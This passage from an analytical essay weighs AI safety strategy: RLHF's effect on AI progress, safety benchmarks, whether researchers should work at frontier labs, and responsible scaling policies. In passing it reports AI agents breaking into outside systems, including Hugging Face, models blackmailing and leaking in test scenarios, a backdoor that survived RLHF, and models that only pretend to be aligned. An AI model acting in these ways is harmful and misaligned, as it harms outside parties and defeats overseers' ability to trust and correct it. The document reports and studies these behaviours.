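Christiano gave most of the credit to factors other than RLHF. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to hold a conversation and made it easy for anyone to try, and the public had not noticed how far models had come since GPT-3. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He pointed to comparisons between an earlier OpenAI model with supervised tuning and a later one with RLHF, which showed a real but modest improvement. Other readers warned that the two models might also differ in their training data.

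Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, provided a rough natural experiment in early 2023, when it behaved aggressively towards some users. Outside observers guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took Sydney's behaviour as evidence that a company could not get a saleable chatbot by supervised training alone. One reader replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. The episode slightly supports Habryka's view, but this depends on the guess about Microsoft's training.

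Christiano also objected more generally to how Habryka assigned credit. He argued that anyone who credits RLHF with $10 billion should also assign shares to the existence of OpenAI, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the invention of the transformer (the design behind modern language models) and the release of GPT-3. He thought shares as generous as Habryka's would add up to something like 100,000% of the variation in AI investment, when the total can only be 100%. Part of their disagreement came from a broader one over whether technology follows underlying trends or chance events.

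Habryka then showed his arithmetic. He estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. He thought roughly half of that varied with circumstances, and half of the variation depended on which products took off. That made $50 billion to $125 billion dependent on products, and $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that amount. Christiano had assumed a much narrower definition of investment. Under the broader definition, he was probably happy to accept the $10 billion, which added only 2% to 5% to the total.

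He also corrected his own objection in Habryka's favour. When causes are independent, their effects partly cancel, and the squares of the effects add up to the square of the total. If investment typically varies by $100 billion for a hundred independent reasons of equal size, each reason typically moves it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Many events can therefore each have a $10 billion effect without implying that investment typically varies by more than $100 billion.

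The remaining disagreement was about how much ChatGPT had sped up AI. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks. Habryka thought the new money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does, and he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race enormously. He also worried about the number of competitors, because he trusted Google and Microsoft less than the existing AGI labs to be careful.

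### Whether the approach can lead to alignment

Even if everyone knew exactly how much RLHF had sped up AI, they could still disagree about whether training AI on people's evaluations can lead to alignment at all. Christiano conceded that if it cannot, this is a powerful argument against RLHF, mostly because the benefits he claimed would not be real.

He did not think the case against the approach was proven. Most of the arguments apply only to AI beyond human level, and nobody knows how far beyond. It is also an open question whether an AI would learn to deceive its trainers despite simple countermeasures. He thought the existing arguments could support a probability of 50% but not 90%.

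A common objection is that RLHF hides problems, so developers see a polite model and stop looking, as in the earlier example of a level 2 method in a level 8 world. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with deliberately weak overseers, to see what goes wrong. He also doubted that leaving superficial problems unsolved would force anyone to find deeper solutions, because developers would patch those problems some other way. That argument is persuasive about commercial developers, but it leaves open whether customers and governments would have been more cautious if the products had kept visibly misbehaving.

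In a December 2022 debate with Christiano, Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture gave a different reason for pessimism. He feared that even an aligned model would become part of a larger system of models and tools that nobody had aligned. Christiano broadly agreed that RLHF would not help with that danger, but he questioned how it differed from the way human institutions already drift as people rely more on computers.

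The AI researcher Stephen Casper also condemns the work, though he thinks alignment techniques are more likely than not already good enough. He expects that disaster is more likely to come from reckless or malicious people, or from complex effects across society. He calls the community's investments in alignment algorithms, including Christiano's 2017 work, doubtfully positive for safety "at best", because he thinks better alignment can bring powerful AI sooner and make misuse more harmful. One critic of Casper, Steven Byrnes, compared alignment with high-security biology laboratories, arguing that inventing precautions is not a waste of time just because some scientists study dangerous viruses without adequate ones. Casper and the hard-alignment grader reach similar verdicts by doubting different terms in the formula for verdicts. Casper doubts *s*, the benefit if the work succeeds, while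 the hard-alignment grader doubts *a*, the chance that it addresses the real problem.

### Turning the estimates into verdicts

The table sets *s* at an invented figure of one percentage point. It keeps the graders' earlier values for a month of preparation, which are 0.1 points for the tractable-alignment grader and 0.5 for the hard-alignment grader. The first row uses Christiano's guess about his own work, and the other rows use Habryka's range for ChatGPT. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Half gives four to eight weeks, and sixteen weeks is his highest figure if RLHF gets all the credit.

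The tractable-alignment grader appears twice. In the first column of verdicts, RLHF counts as a step towards debate and other improvements, so *a* is 0.7. In the second, RLHF has to succeed by itself, so *a* has an invented value of 0.2.

| Speed-up from RLHF | d (months) | V, tractable-alignment, RLHF as a first step | V, tractable-alignment, RLHF alone | V, hard-alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
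| 4 days | 0.13 | +0.69 | +0.19 | −0.02 |
| 4 weeks | 0.92 | +0.61 | +0.11 | −0.41 |
| 8 weeks | 1.84 | +0.52 | +0.02 | −0.87 |
| 16 weeks | 3.68 | +0.33 | −0.17 | −1.79 |

Over most of this range, the belief about whether the approach can work matters more. If a tractable-alignment grader switches from Christiano's estimate to Habryka's highest one, the score falls by about 0.35 points and the grader still approves of the work as a first step. The score falls by 0.5 points if the grader keeps Christiano's estimate but decides that RLHF won't lead to anything further. The hard-alignment grader is almost indifferent at four days, because this grader's verdict flips at about three days, but would strongly approve (+0.63) if persuaded that *a* was 0.7.

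Once the speed-up exceeds about six weeks, the verdict depends mostly on how much a month is worth. Someone who values each month at half a point would condemn the work even with *a* at 0.7. Habryka's numbers also matter to anyone who considers alignment tractable but RLHF a dead end, because the verdict in that column turns negative between eight and sixteen weeks.

The claim that others would have done the work anyway supports Christiano's defence less than he suggests. If the work only brought RLHF forward by a year, both its harm and its benefit shrink, and V moves towards zero without changing sign. One reader made a similar point and concluded that the work must have been neutral. Christiano replied that most research has an effect only by making things happen sooner. That is true, but it applies to the acceleration of AI as well as to the safety benefit.

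Christiano's argument about a later jump depends on which months matter most. He thought losing a week in 2018 did little harm because so few people were then working to reduce the risk. If a month was worth 0.05 points to the hard-alignment grader instead of 0.5, this grader would tolerate a speed-up of a month instead of three days. The argument fits Christiano's early research better than the race after ChatGPT, which may have shortened the later years he considered most valuable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the general point that when AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use the systems at each level of ability before stronger ones replace them.

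There is some evidence on whether safety research needs powerful models as much as Christiano supposed. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* uses an AI classifier to assess 477 papers and posts on AI safety from 2019 to 2025. Only 2.7% were classified as needing the most capable models of their time for their central result, while stronger models helped with another 32.9%. Among highly cited work, the share that needed them was 7.3%. In a hand check of ten classifications, five were judged correct and the other five were off by one level. These results weaken the idea that safety research must wait for the most capable models, but Christiano's claim was about systems nearer to being dangerous, which hardly existed for most of that period. The dataset also omits unpublished research inside frontier labs.

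To the normal-technology grader, a method that made a confusing technology useful to millions of people looks like an ordinary success.

### Attempts to measure spillover

Nobody has measured how much RLHF shortened the time to powerful AI. Researchers have studied narrower questions, beginning with whether safety researchers' tests can distinguish a safer model from a more capable one.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known study, *Safetywashing*. They collected the scores of 26 chat models and 27 base models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the single combination of tests along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation among chat models, and each model's position on it served as its capabilities score. The team compared the models' ranking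 on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using a correlation that runs from −100% for reversed rankings to 100% for identical ones. For comparison, the capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Benchmark (higher scores mean safer) | Correlation with capabilities, chat models |
|---|---|
| ETHICS: recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
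| TruthfulQA: avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench: quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena: votes by users | 62.1% |
| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capabilities closely. A company could therefore train a larger model, score higher on these benchmarks and advertise the result as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena bear most directly on RLHF because they measure what people prefer, and people prefer competent answers. The negative figures show that other problems grew with ability, as more capable models flattered users more and knew more that could help an attacker. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) explains the last effect by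 noting that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can give dangerous help that GPT-2 could not.

The study is limited as evidence about spillover because it compares finished models, so it can't show whether a particular safety technique made any of them more capable. A high correlation would also appear if capability made models safer without any extra effort. In their own summary, *The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, the researchers draw roughly that conclusion and advise safety researchers to leave such properties to others. They add that correlations can change as models improve, and that a benchmark may miss the property it is meant to measure. A hard-alignment grader would stress the second warning, since a test of pleasant answers can't detect a model that only pretends to be aligned. One reader also criticised the study for using the term "slope" without explaining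 it in the methods section, and suggested reporting how much scores vary between models. One of the researchers agreed that this was the more natural description.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often ranked models differently. Results on BBQ-accuracy, a test of social bias, matched results on reasoning tests more closely than they matched results on other bias tests, yet BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new models. Ren and colleagues had earlier found a similar problem with one version of BBQ. If safety benchmarks don't measure the same thing, an average correlation between "safety" and "capability" means little.

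Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied models acting as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Models that scored higher on tests of knowledge tended to complete more tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). When the team added newer models, the second correlation weakened to −0.16, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish that it had changed. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared when the sample grew to eighteen. Safety also differed between developers, even among models with similar knowledge scores. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, likewise concludes that safety and capability are only partly correlated, and that training aimed at safety reduced vulnerability more than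 greater capability alone would predict.

Two papers from January 2026 come closer to measuring a method's spillover, because they change how a model is trained and then test its abilities. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that adding safety measures during pretraining did little harm to capability and may have raised it slightly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic data to pretraining to improve alignment, finds a marginal effect on general capabilities. It also explains that developers are more likely to adopt a technique when its *safety tax*, the lost performance or extra effort that comes with making a system safe, is low. RLHF's benefits outweighed its tax, which is why companies adopted it and also why critics blame it. Companies may not want to use a technique that has no spillover.

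Neither paper measures effects on investment, where Habryka thought most of the harm lay. RLHF could speed up AI by turning a model's existing abilities into a popular product, even if it barely changed those abilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews evidence for a related hypothesis, that some training done after pretraining changes a model's visible behaviour more readily than its deeper knowledge and reasoning. The evidence comes from selected models and does not show that safety training changes only visible behaviour. If the hypothesis holds for RLHF, the method added little raw capability, but it may also have done little to make models safer beyond their visible behaviour, which would lower *a* as well as *d*.

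### RLHF in current training

By October 2025, RLHF had spread beyond research, and Dung and Mai called it a default ingredient in many training pipelines because developers can add it to other kinds of training at moderate cost. They describe the standard recipe as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF. A close successor, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, replaces or supplements the human raters with an AI that judges answers against written principles. This makes judgments cheaper to collect and easier to extend to harder tasks. The method corresponds to level 3 on the scale of alignment difficulty.

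The method's limits have also become easier to study, as Christiano hoped. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which RLHF and other standard techniques together failed to remove a hidden "backdoor", a trigger phrase that made a model misbehave. Someone who assumes alignment is hard can cite this as a sign that feedback training hides faults. Christiano could answer that the experiment is the kind of research he wanted RLHF to make possible.

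Christiano's larger hope was that RLHF would lead to stronger methods, and the record on that is less favourable. Dung and Mai find that AI feedback and several other techniques combine easily with the standard recipe. Debate and amplification, in which a person supervises a hard task by splitting it into easier parts for AI systems, fit less well. They assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment together, whereas today's models learn most of their abilities in pretraining, before the feedback begins. Christiano had hoped to reach both methods through RLHF, so the +0.69 in the table depends on successors that the standard recipe does not yet include.

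## Safety researchers working at frontier AI companies

One defender of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI thought that people worried about AI did more damage by going to work there than the grant did. Christiano did his research on human feedback in such a job. Many more people now face the choice of whether to work at a frontier AI company, and among those who fear catastrophe, some have chosen to and others have decided against it.

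### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy and came to lead a team that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its model, Claude, should behave. AI companies call such a document a model spec or a constitution.

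Carlsmith's views on AI risk would have led many readers to expect him to refuse a job at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave a double-digit probability that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building will destroy humanity's future. The most promising plan he knows for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is to get lucky or to have weaker AI systems solve the problem. Getting lucky would mean that alignment turns out not to need rapid scientific advances. Otherwise, people would have to rely on AI systems to do a great deal of new science quickly, even though people can barely check the systems' work and the systems may be working against them. Writing this plan out in detail made him more pessimistic.

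His route from these beliefs to the job has seven steps:

1. Nobody has a plan that would bring the risk from superintelligence down to a level that a prudent civilisation would accept.
2. The medical and economic benefits do not justify that risk at present, so a wiser world would not let any company, Anthropic included, build superintelligence yet.
3. The only viable justification for trying is that someone else may build it anyway, and some developers do seem determined to.
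4. A frontier lab can do useful things that outsiders cannot, and Anthropic is unusually likely to do them.
5. These things are worth more than the harm Anthropic does by intensifying the race and shortening timelines, so Anthropic is net positive in expectation.
6. Even if step 5 is wrong, one person's work there can still do good.
7. His own background suits the work on Claude's spec, and he would learn how frontier development really works.

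Steps 1 and 2 compare building superintelligence with a world in which nobody builds it. From step 3 onwards, the comparison is with a world in which others carry on. Because the comparison changes, Carlsmith can condemn the whole enterprise and join part of it without contradicting himself. The argument also depends heavily on step 3, which would fail if Anthropic's competitors would stop when Anthropic did. Carlsmith considers this possibility in a footnote, where he treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone would gain if all held back but each is tempted to go ahead. He answers that some competitors say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic would not get them to hold back by doing so itself.

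Step 6 makes step 5 less important than it looks. Carlsmith says that Anthropic's overall effect is not "a decisive crux" for him. By default, an employee strengthens whatever the employer is doing, which is a reason to avoid harmful employers, but a particular job can have the opposite effect. In the formula V = a·s − d·m, a company's speed-up may do more harm than its safety work does good, while one alignment researcher there adds something to *s* and very little to *d*. Carlsmith names Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez as people whose safety work at Anthropic seems right to him.

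A hard-alignment grader would first dispute the seventh step. If most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey their spec, a better spec does little to reduce it. Carlsmith gives this objection some weight. He replies that a model might cause a catastrophe while following badly chosen instructions, that a spec's content may affect how well developers can train a model to obey it, and that specs also bear on other dangers, such as misuse by people seeking power. These replies raise *a* above zero, but hardly to the value a tractable-alignment grader would assume.

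Carlsmith also lists downsides that the formula leaves out. Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety, which exposes the field to one company's mistakes. Salary, equity and colleagues can bias a person's judgment, and outsiders may see his joining the company as an endorsement. He negotiated the right to publish freely on anything except his work for the company, and he says he will leave if the job turns out to be a mistake.

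One reader said the essay fully justified not working at Anthropic but reached the opposite conclusion, and thought Carlsmith should lobby for an international treaty instead. Another replied that Carlsmith found the objections weaker than the first reader did. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Carlsmith a "sellout" in an exchange with Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. She said nobody who is serious about safety can work at Anthropic.

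### Whether the world is better off with Anthropic

For step 5, Carlsmith compares the AI industry with and without Anthropic and thinks it would be worse without the company. He expects the company's benefits to include alignment research on the most capable models, public demonstrations of alarming behaviour, support for the right regulation, and a switch to large-scale automated alignment research when the time comes. He adds that a fair comparison must include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise do. Some might strengthen a less careful company, and others might work in government or at non-profits. He lists the concentration of talent at Anthropic as one reason the company might be net negative, and he is less sure of his conclusion than he would like to be.

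Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended the company's existence by describing a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is possible and competition spreads it. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies take much more interest in a practice after a few recruits have mentioned it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens. But he points out that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which induces others to race, and that a company could set the same example from second place. He also considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate".

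That last judgment, about how difficult alignment is, matters most. If careful engineering is enough to align powerful AI, then copying Anthropic's practices across the industry could reduce the risk everywhere, which may justify a somewhat faster race. If it is not enough, the industry will copy methods that fail and have less time to find others.

Anthropic's record partly supports both sides. Carlsmith reports evidence that early investors believed the company had committed not to push the frontier, which it now does. He thinks it did hold back in the past and gave something up to do so, and he distinguishes abandoning a sincere reluctance from breaking a promise. He also accepts that its researchers have helped to speed up AI, for instance through Amodei's work on the early GPT models. He thinks the company's revisions of its voluntary safety policy may have been reasonable, but that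 they show how little such policies can guarantee.

Carlsmith is wary of any case for Anthropic that depends on the company doing the right thing at a crippling commercial cost. Yet he thinks it may eventually be right for Anthropic to drop out of the race unilaterally and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it gives away. He does not say how to tell when that time has come. When one reader asked about this, another wondered whether investors would replace Amodei with someone who would maximise profits. As that reader understood it, a trust meant to protect the company's mission controlled three of the five board seats in late 2024, but a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change the trust first. Anyone who judges Anthropic on the assumption that alignment is hard would consider dropping out about the most valuable thing it could do, but that is also the good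 act Carlsmith is least willing to count on.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he accused both companies of racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and left the industry.

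According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and he found its efforts sincere. But he came to believe that no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses people across a wide range of tasks unless governments step in or the whole industry slows down. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* adds that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He feared what the pressure to race would lead it to do later. He left after four months, two months before his shares would have vested.

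Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" do so. He stayed in his job. Hindustan Times reports in *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

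Coxon and Hubinger agree that the risk is grave and that there is no plan, so p(doom) cannot explain why one left and the other stayed. Their disagreement is closer to Carlsmith's third step. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes Coxon's description of his colleagues, who understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He called entering the race on those terms a hubristic gamble. In a longer version of his statement, in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he argued that rushing to align superintelligence should require extraordinary confidence that no better path exists, and he thought one might. He also thought recent incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems had made it easier for American labs to agree on a slower pace, though he did not think the world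 was on course to avoid a global race.

The two men also did different work. Coxon did pretraining research, which makes models more capable, so his leaving took away a contribution to faster AI development and almost no safety benefit. If Hubinger left, safety work would lose his contribution and development would barely slow. A grader who considers only safety gained and time lost could therefore approve of both decisions. Carlsmith could too, because his sixth step defends safety researchers but offers no defense of someone in Coxon's position. A grader who wants the most careful company to stay ahead of its rivals has a reason to object to Coxon's leaving, because his work directly served that goal.

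### Alexander's case against unilateral stops

That wish for a lead is central to *Against SURA*, which Scott Alexander published in October 2026. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Under his definition, which Mowshowitz quotes in a long reply, companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if others will race on, and their worried employees should quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment. Under SURA, countries that take alignment seriously should also ban or tightly restrict AI progress whatever their rivals do.

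Alexander sorts strategies into two groups. Plan A covers every attempt to get a global pause, which he supports and considers the best outcome. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on his blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter repeatedly explains that the pause would bind both America and China. A later post, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, explains how the pause would work. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and the chips would eventually carry software that let either country halt them.

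Plan C is the fallback if no pause comes. In the summary that Vitalik Buterin gives in his own reply to Alexander, it runs as follows:

1. The companies that take alignment seriously race ahead and widen their lead over the others.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves.
3. They spend the lead on making one AI system as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

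Alexander expects Plan A to fail more often than not, so he thinks a large share of good futures depend on Plan C. A demand for unilateral stops threatens that plan because only people who already fear AI are likely to comply. If they leave, careful companies lose their lead and the staff who would have used it to work on alignment, while careless companies keep their staff. Alexander adds that the demand also makes a global pause less likely.

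In an exchange with Oliver Habryka, Alexander put his overall p(doom) at 25% and gave a really good version of Plan C a more than 90% chance of working. He explained that doom was probably a little less than half as likely in such a favourable world as in general. Half of 25% is 12.5%, so his reasoning supports a figure of about 88% or 89%, slightly below the one he stated. More importantly, his estimate is for the plan done very well. If we assume, for illustration, a 10% chance of a global pause and a 95% chance that things go well after one, an overall p(doom) of 25% implies that the ordinary version of Plan C works about 73% of the time.

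Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese labs 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. A careful company that kept its best model private would give them less to copy, which might stretch the lead towards the upper figure. But a careless competitor could also be American and much closer. If Habryka is right that alignment needs far more than a year, even the longer lead would be too short.

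Mowshowitz restates Alexander's position as the claim that SURA makes sense only to someone who believes some combination of four things, and he answers each.

| Assumption | Mowshowitz's answer |
|---|---|
| Alignment will almost surely fail, at least under Plan C's conditions | Very uncertain; he respects the pessimists' arguments but is not fully convinced |
| Racing to superintelligence is wrong in itself | It seems so, though costs and benefits may sometimes override this |
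| Racing uses up valuable time | Obviously true to some extent; the question is how much time, and what it is worth |
| Public resignations help to bring about a pause | Obviously true; again the question is how much |

He thinks SURA might be defensible even if all four were false, because the list is incomplete. He agrees with Alexander that Plan C would be wrecked if everyone obeyed SURA, and he thinks Alexander's best point is that Plan A will probably fail. But he doubts that a few more resignations would do the same damage, and he expects reasonable versions of SURA to help both plans.

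His reasons for taking the first assumption seriously also imply three conditions for a 90% chance of success. Patching together current methods until AI can take over alignment research has to be a workable strategy. The labs have to carry it out competently, which he doubts they would do, judging by their current performance. People then have to do something sensible with the aligned AI they get. If the three conditions were independent and each had a 50% chance of being met, the plan would have a one-in-eight chance of working. A "really good" Plan C assumes competence, but the other two conditions would still need about a 95% chance each to reach 90% together. In *The Curve Bends You*, Mowshowitz describes the same split among people at an AI conference that autumn. Some gave the approach only a small chance, perhaps 10%, of killing everyone, while Mowshowitz considers it probably suicidal.

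Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objects that Alexander argued against the weakest kind of unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a lab stops work on capabilities, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if nobody follows. The lab keeps its people and risks only part of its lead. Alexander could answer that a lab might instead promise to pause if others do, which would require no sacrifice until they agree. Irving thinks such promises are harder to obtain than they sound, because a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies seldom do.

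### How the verdict on a safety job changes with the odds

Suppose that a safety researcher can either take a job at a careful frontier lab or turn it down and campaign for a global pause. Let *q* be the chance of a pause, *u* the chance that things go well after one, and *c* the chance that the fallback works. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then

S = q·u + (1 − q)·c

All the numbers in this example are invented except the 90%, which comes from Alexander. Before the researcher chooses, *q* is 10% in every row, and *u* is 95%. The job improves the odds that the fallback works by 1%, so odds of 9 to 1 become 9.09 to 1. The campaign adds 0.4 percentage points to the chance of a pause. Both effects are far too large for one person, but dividing both by a thousand would not change which option is better. Gains are in percentage points of S.

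| Chance that the fallback works (c) | Gain from the job | Gain from refusing and campaigning | Job minus campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.02 | +0.06 |
| 70% | 0.19 | 0.10 | +0.09 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.18 | +0.04 |
| 25% | 0.17 | 0.28 | −0.11 |
| 5% | 0.04 | 0.36 | −0.32 |

The decision flips at a *c* of about 41%, which corresponds to a p(doom) of about 54%. Someone with Alexander's 25% would take the job. A grader who assumes alignment is tractable would also take it, but one who assumes alignment is hard would refuse.

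The job loses to campaigning mainly because campaigning becomes more valuable. From the top row to the bottom, the gain from the job falls by half, while the gain from campaigning grows eighteenfold. A pause rescues only futures that would not otherwise be safe, which are few if the fallback is almost sure to work and nearly all if it is almost sure to fail. The job is most useful in the middle of the range, where success is in real doubt.

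Pessimism about alignment is therefore not enough reason to condemn the job. If refusing it did not raise the chance of a pause, so that *q* stayed at 10% either way, taking the job would be the better choice in every row, including the last. To condemn it, a grader also needs the third or fourth assumption on Mowshowitz's list. Under the third, the job uses up time. If it sped up powerful AI enough to subtract 0.05 points, it would do net harm at a *c* of 5% but still narrowly beat campaigning at 90%.

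The fourth assumption can change the verdict as much as alignment difficulty does. If campaigning adds only 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a pause, the flip point for *c* drops to about 10%, and all but the most pessimistic graders should take the job. If it adds one percentage point, the flip point rises to about 81%, and even someone who shares Alexander's p(doom) should refuse.

Coxon's resignation is the best recent evidence on how much a refusal can achieve. Within days, the leaders of rival labs agreed that development should slow down, and Anthropic later delayed a training run. Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI gained as much importance to voters in one week as in the whole previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Nate Soares, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, had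 six members of Congress come to one meeting with questions.

It is unclear how much of this Coxon caused. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face two months earlier, and lawmakers were reacting to both events. President Trump and the Chinese government dismissed the warnings, and a global pause needs both countries. Later resignations will probably attract less notice than his did. Coxon also drew attention because he had worked at two frontier labs, experience that people who refuse such jobs from the start don't have. Hubinger gave a similar warning without leaving, so a researcher may be able to get some of the campaign's benefit and keep the job, provided the employer tolerates it.

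### Buterin's objection

None of this arithmetic would satisfy Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and has long admired Alexander. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he says that Plan C, despite its careful tone, amounts to the same thing as cruder calls for America to win the AI race. He says both hold that powerful AI is dangerous, that "we are the good guys", and that we should therefore build it first.

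Buterin tests Plan C with a version of the golden rule, learned from Alexander's own essays, that asks people to act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. Reasoned debate passes because it favours whoever is right, but violence works equally well for anyone and so fails. Buterin groups Plan C with violence because every lab and government can call itself the responsible one, and if they all act on that belief, they all race. He objects to the rule the plan follows, so his objection would hold even if the plan's chance of success rose from 5% to 90%. Graders who judge by moral rules can therefore condemn Plan C without estimating how hard alignment is.

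Carlsmith gives a partial answer in his footnote on the prisoner's dilemma, where he suggests that a rule everyone ought to follow is a poor guide when some participants have announced that they will break it. Buterin would presumably reply that each participant says this about the others. Alexander has a better defence in Plan A, since a pause that either country can enforce on the other passes the test, and he offers Plan C only in case Plan A fails. But the careful companies have to start widening their lead, the first step of Plan C, before anyone knows whether a pause will come.

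People who doubt that superintelligence is near can also raise this objection. Buterin notes that anyone who expects AI to be "only" as important as the industrial revolution will naturally want all of humanity to share it. Someone who judges safety strategies on the assumption that AI is a normal technology would see little catastrophic risk for Carlsmith to reduce or for Coxon to protest against, but would have reason to worry about a plan that puts the most capable AI in the hands of one or two companies.

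## Voluntary safety frameworks written by AI companies

Carlsmith thought that Anthropic's revisions of its voluntary safety policy showed how little such policies can guarantee. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic calls its policy a *responsible scaling policy* (RSP), where scaling means building more capable models, usually with more computing power. Many people who worried about AI risk saw these policies as a compromise that let companies keep scaling for the time being if they promised to stop at a certain level of danger.

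### How the policies work

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, developed the idea in 2023 together with Holden Karnofsky. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), it expected widespread adoption of good policies to lower the risk of catastrophe significantly, though it did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough. A policy of this kind has four main parts:

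1. **Capability thresholds.** The company names abilities that would make a model too dangerous for its current protections.
2. **Tests.** It checks its models regularly for early signs of those abilities.
3. **Required safeguards.** For each threshold, it describes the protections it must have in place.
4. **A response.** If a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready, the company stops training or releasing such models until they are.

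Anthropic called its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It designed ASL-3 mainly for models that could help people with a basic scientific education make chemical or biological weapons. Such models needed filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, also had to be secure enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal them and governments would find it expensive to do so. Anthropic left ASL-4 largely undefined but promised to define it before scaling past ASL-3.

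The policy also had an escape clause. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the clause to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another company was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, as long as Anthropic admitted the danger and pressed the US government to act.

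### The dispute of 2023

Evan Hubinger, who had helped draft Anthropic's policy, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that RSPs were the most effective way he knew to pause AI. He said that anyone who wants a pause should have a condition in mind for ending it, and could ask companies and governments to write that condition into an RSP. He also thought companies would give up possible future profits more readily than present ones.

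Hubinger's plan relied on a distinction between what a model can do and what it would choose to do. He thought careful engineers could already measure whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried. Nobody knew how to measure reliably whether it would try. At first, companies would only have to show that their models were too weak to take over. Governments would then turn the policies into law. Once models were strong enough to pose a takeover risk, a company could continue only if it understood its model well enough to rule out hidden deception. If nobody had learned how to do that, scaling would stop until somebody did.

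Hubinger was therefore pessimistic about alignment, and could be optimistic about humanity's chances only if people had powerful tools for seeing inside AI models. But he was hopeful about governments, and expected tests to reveal dangerous abilities while there was still time to legislate.

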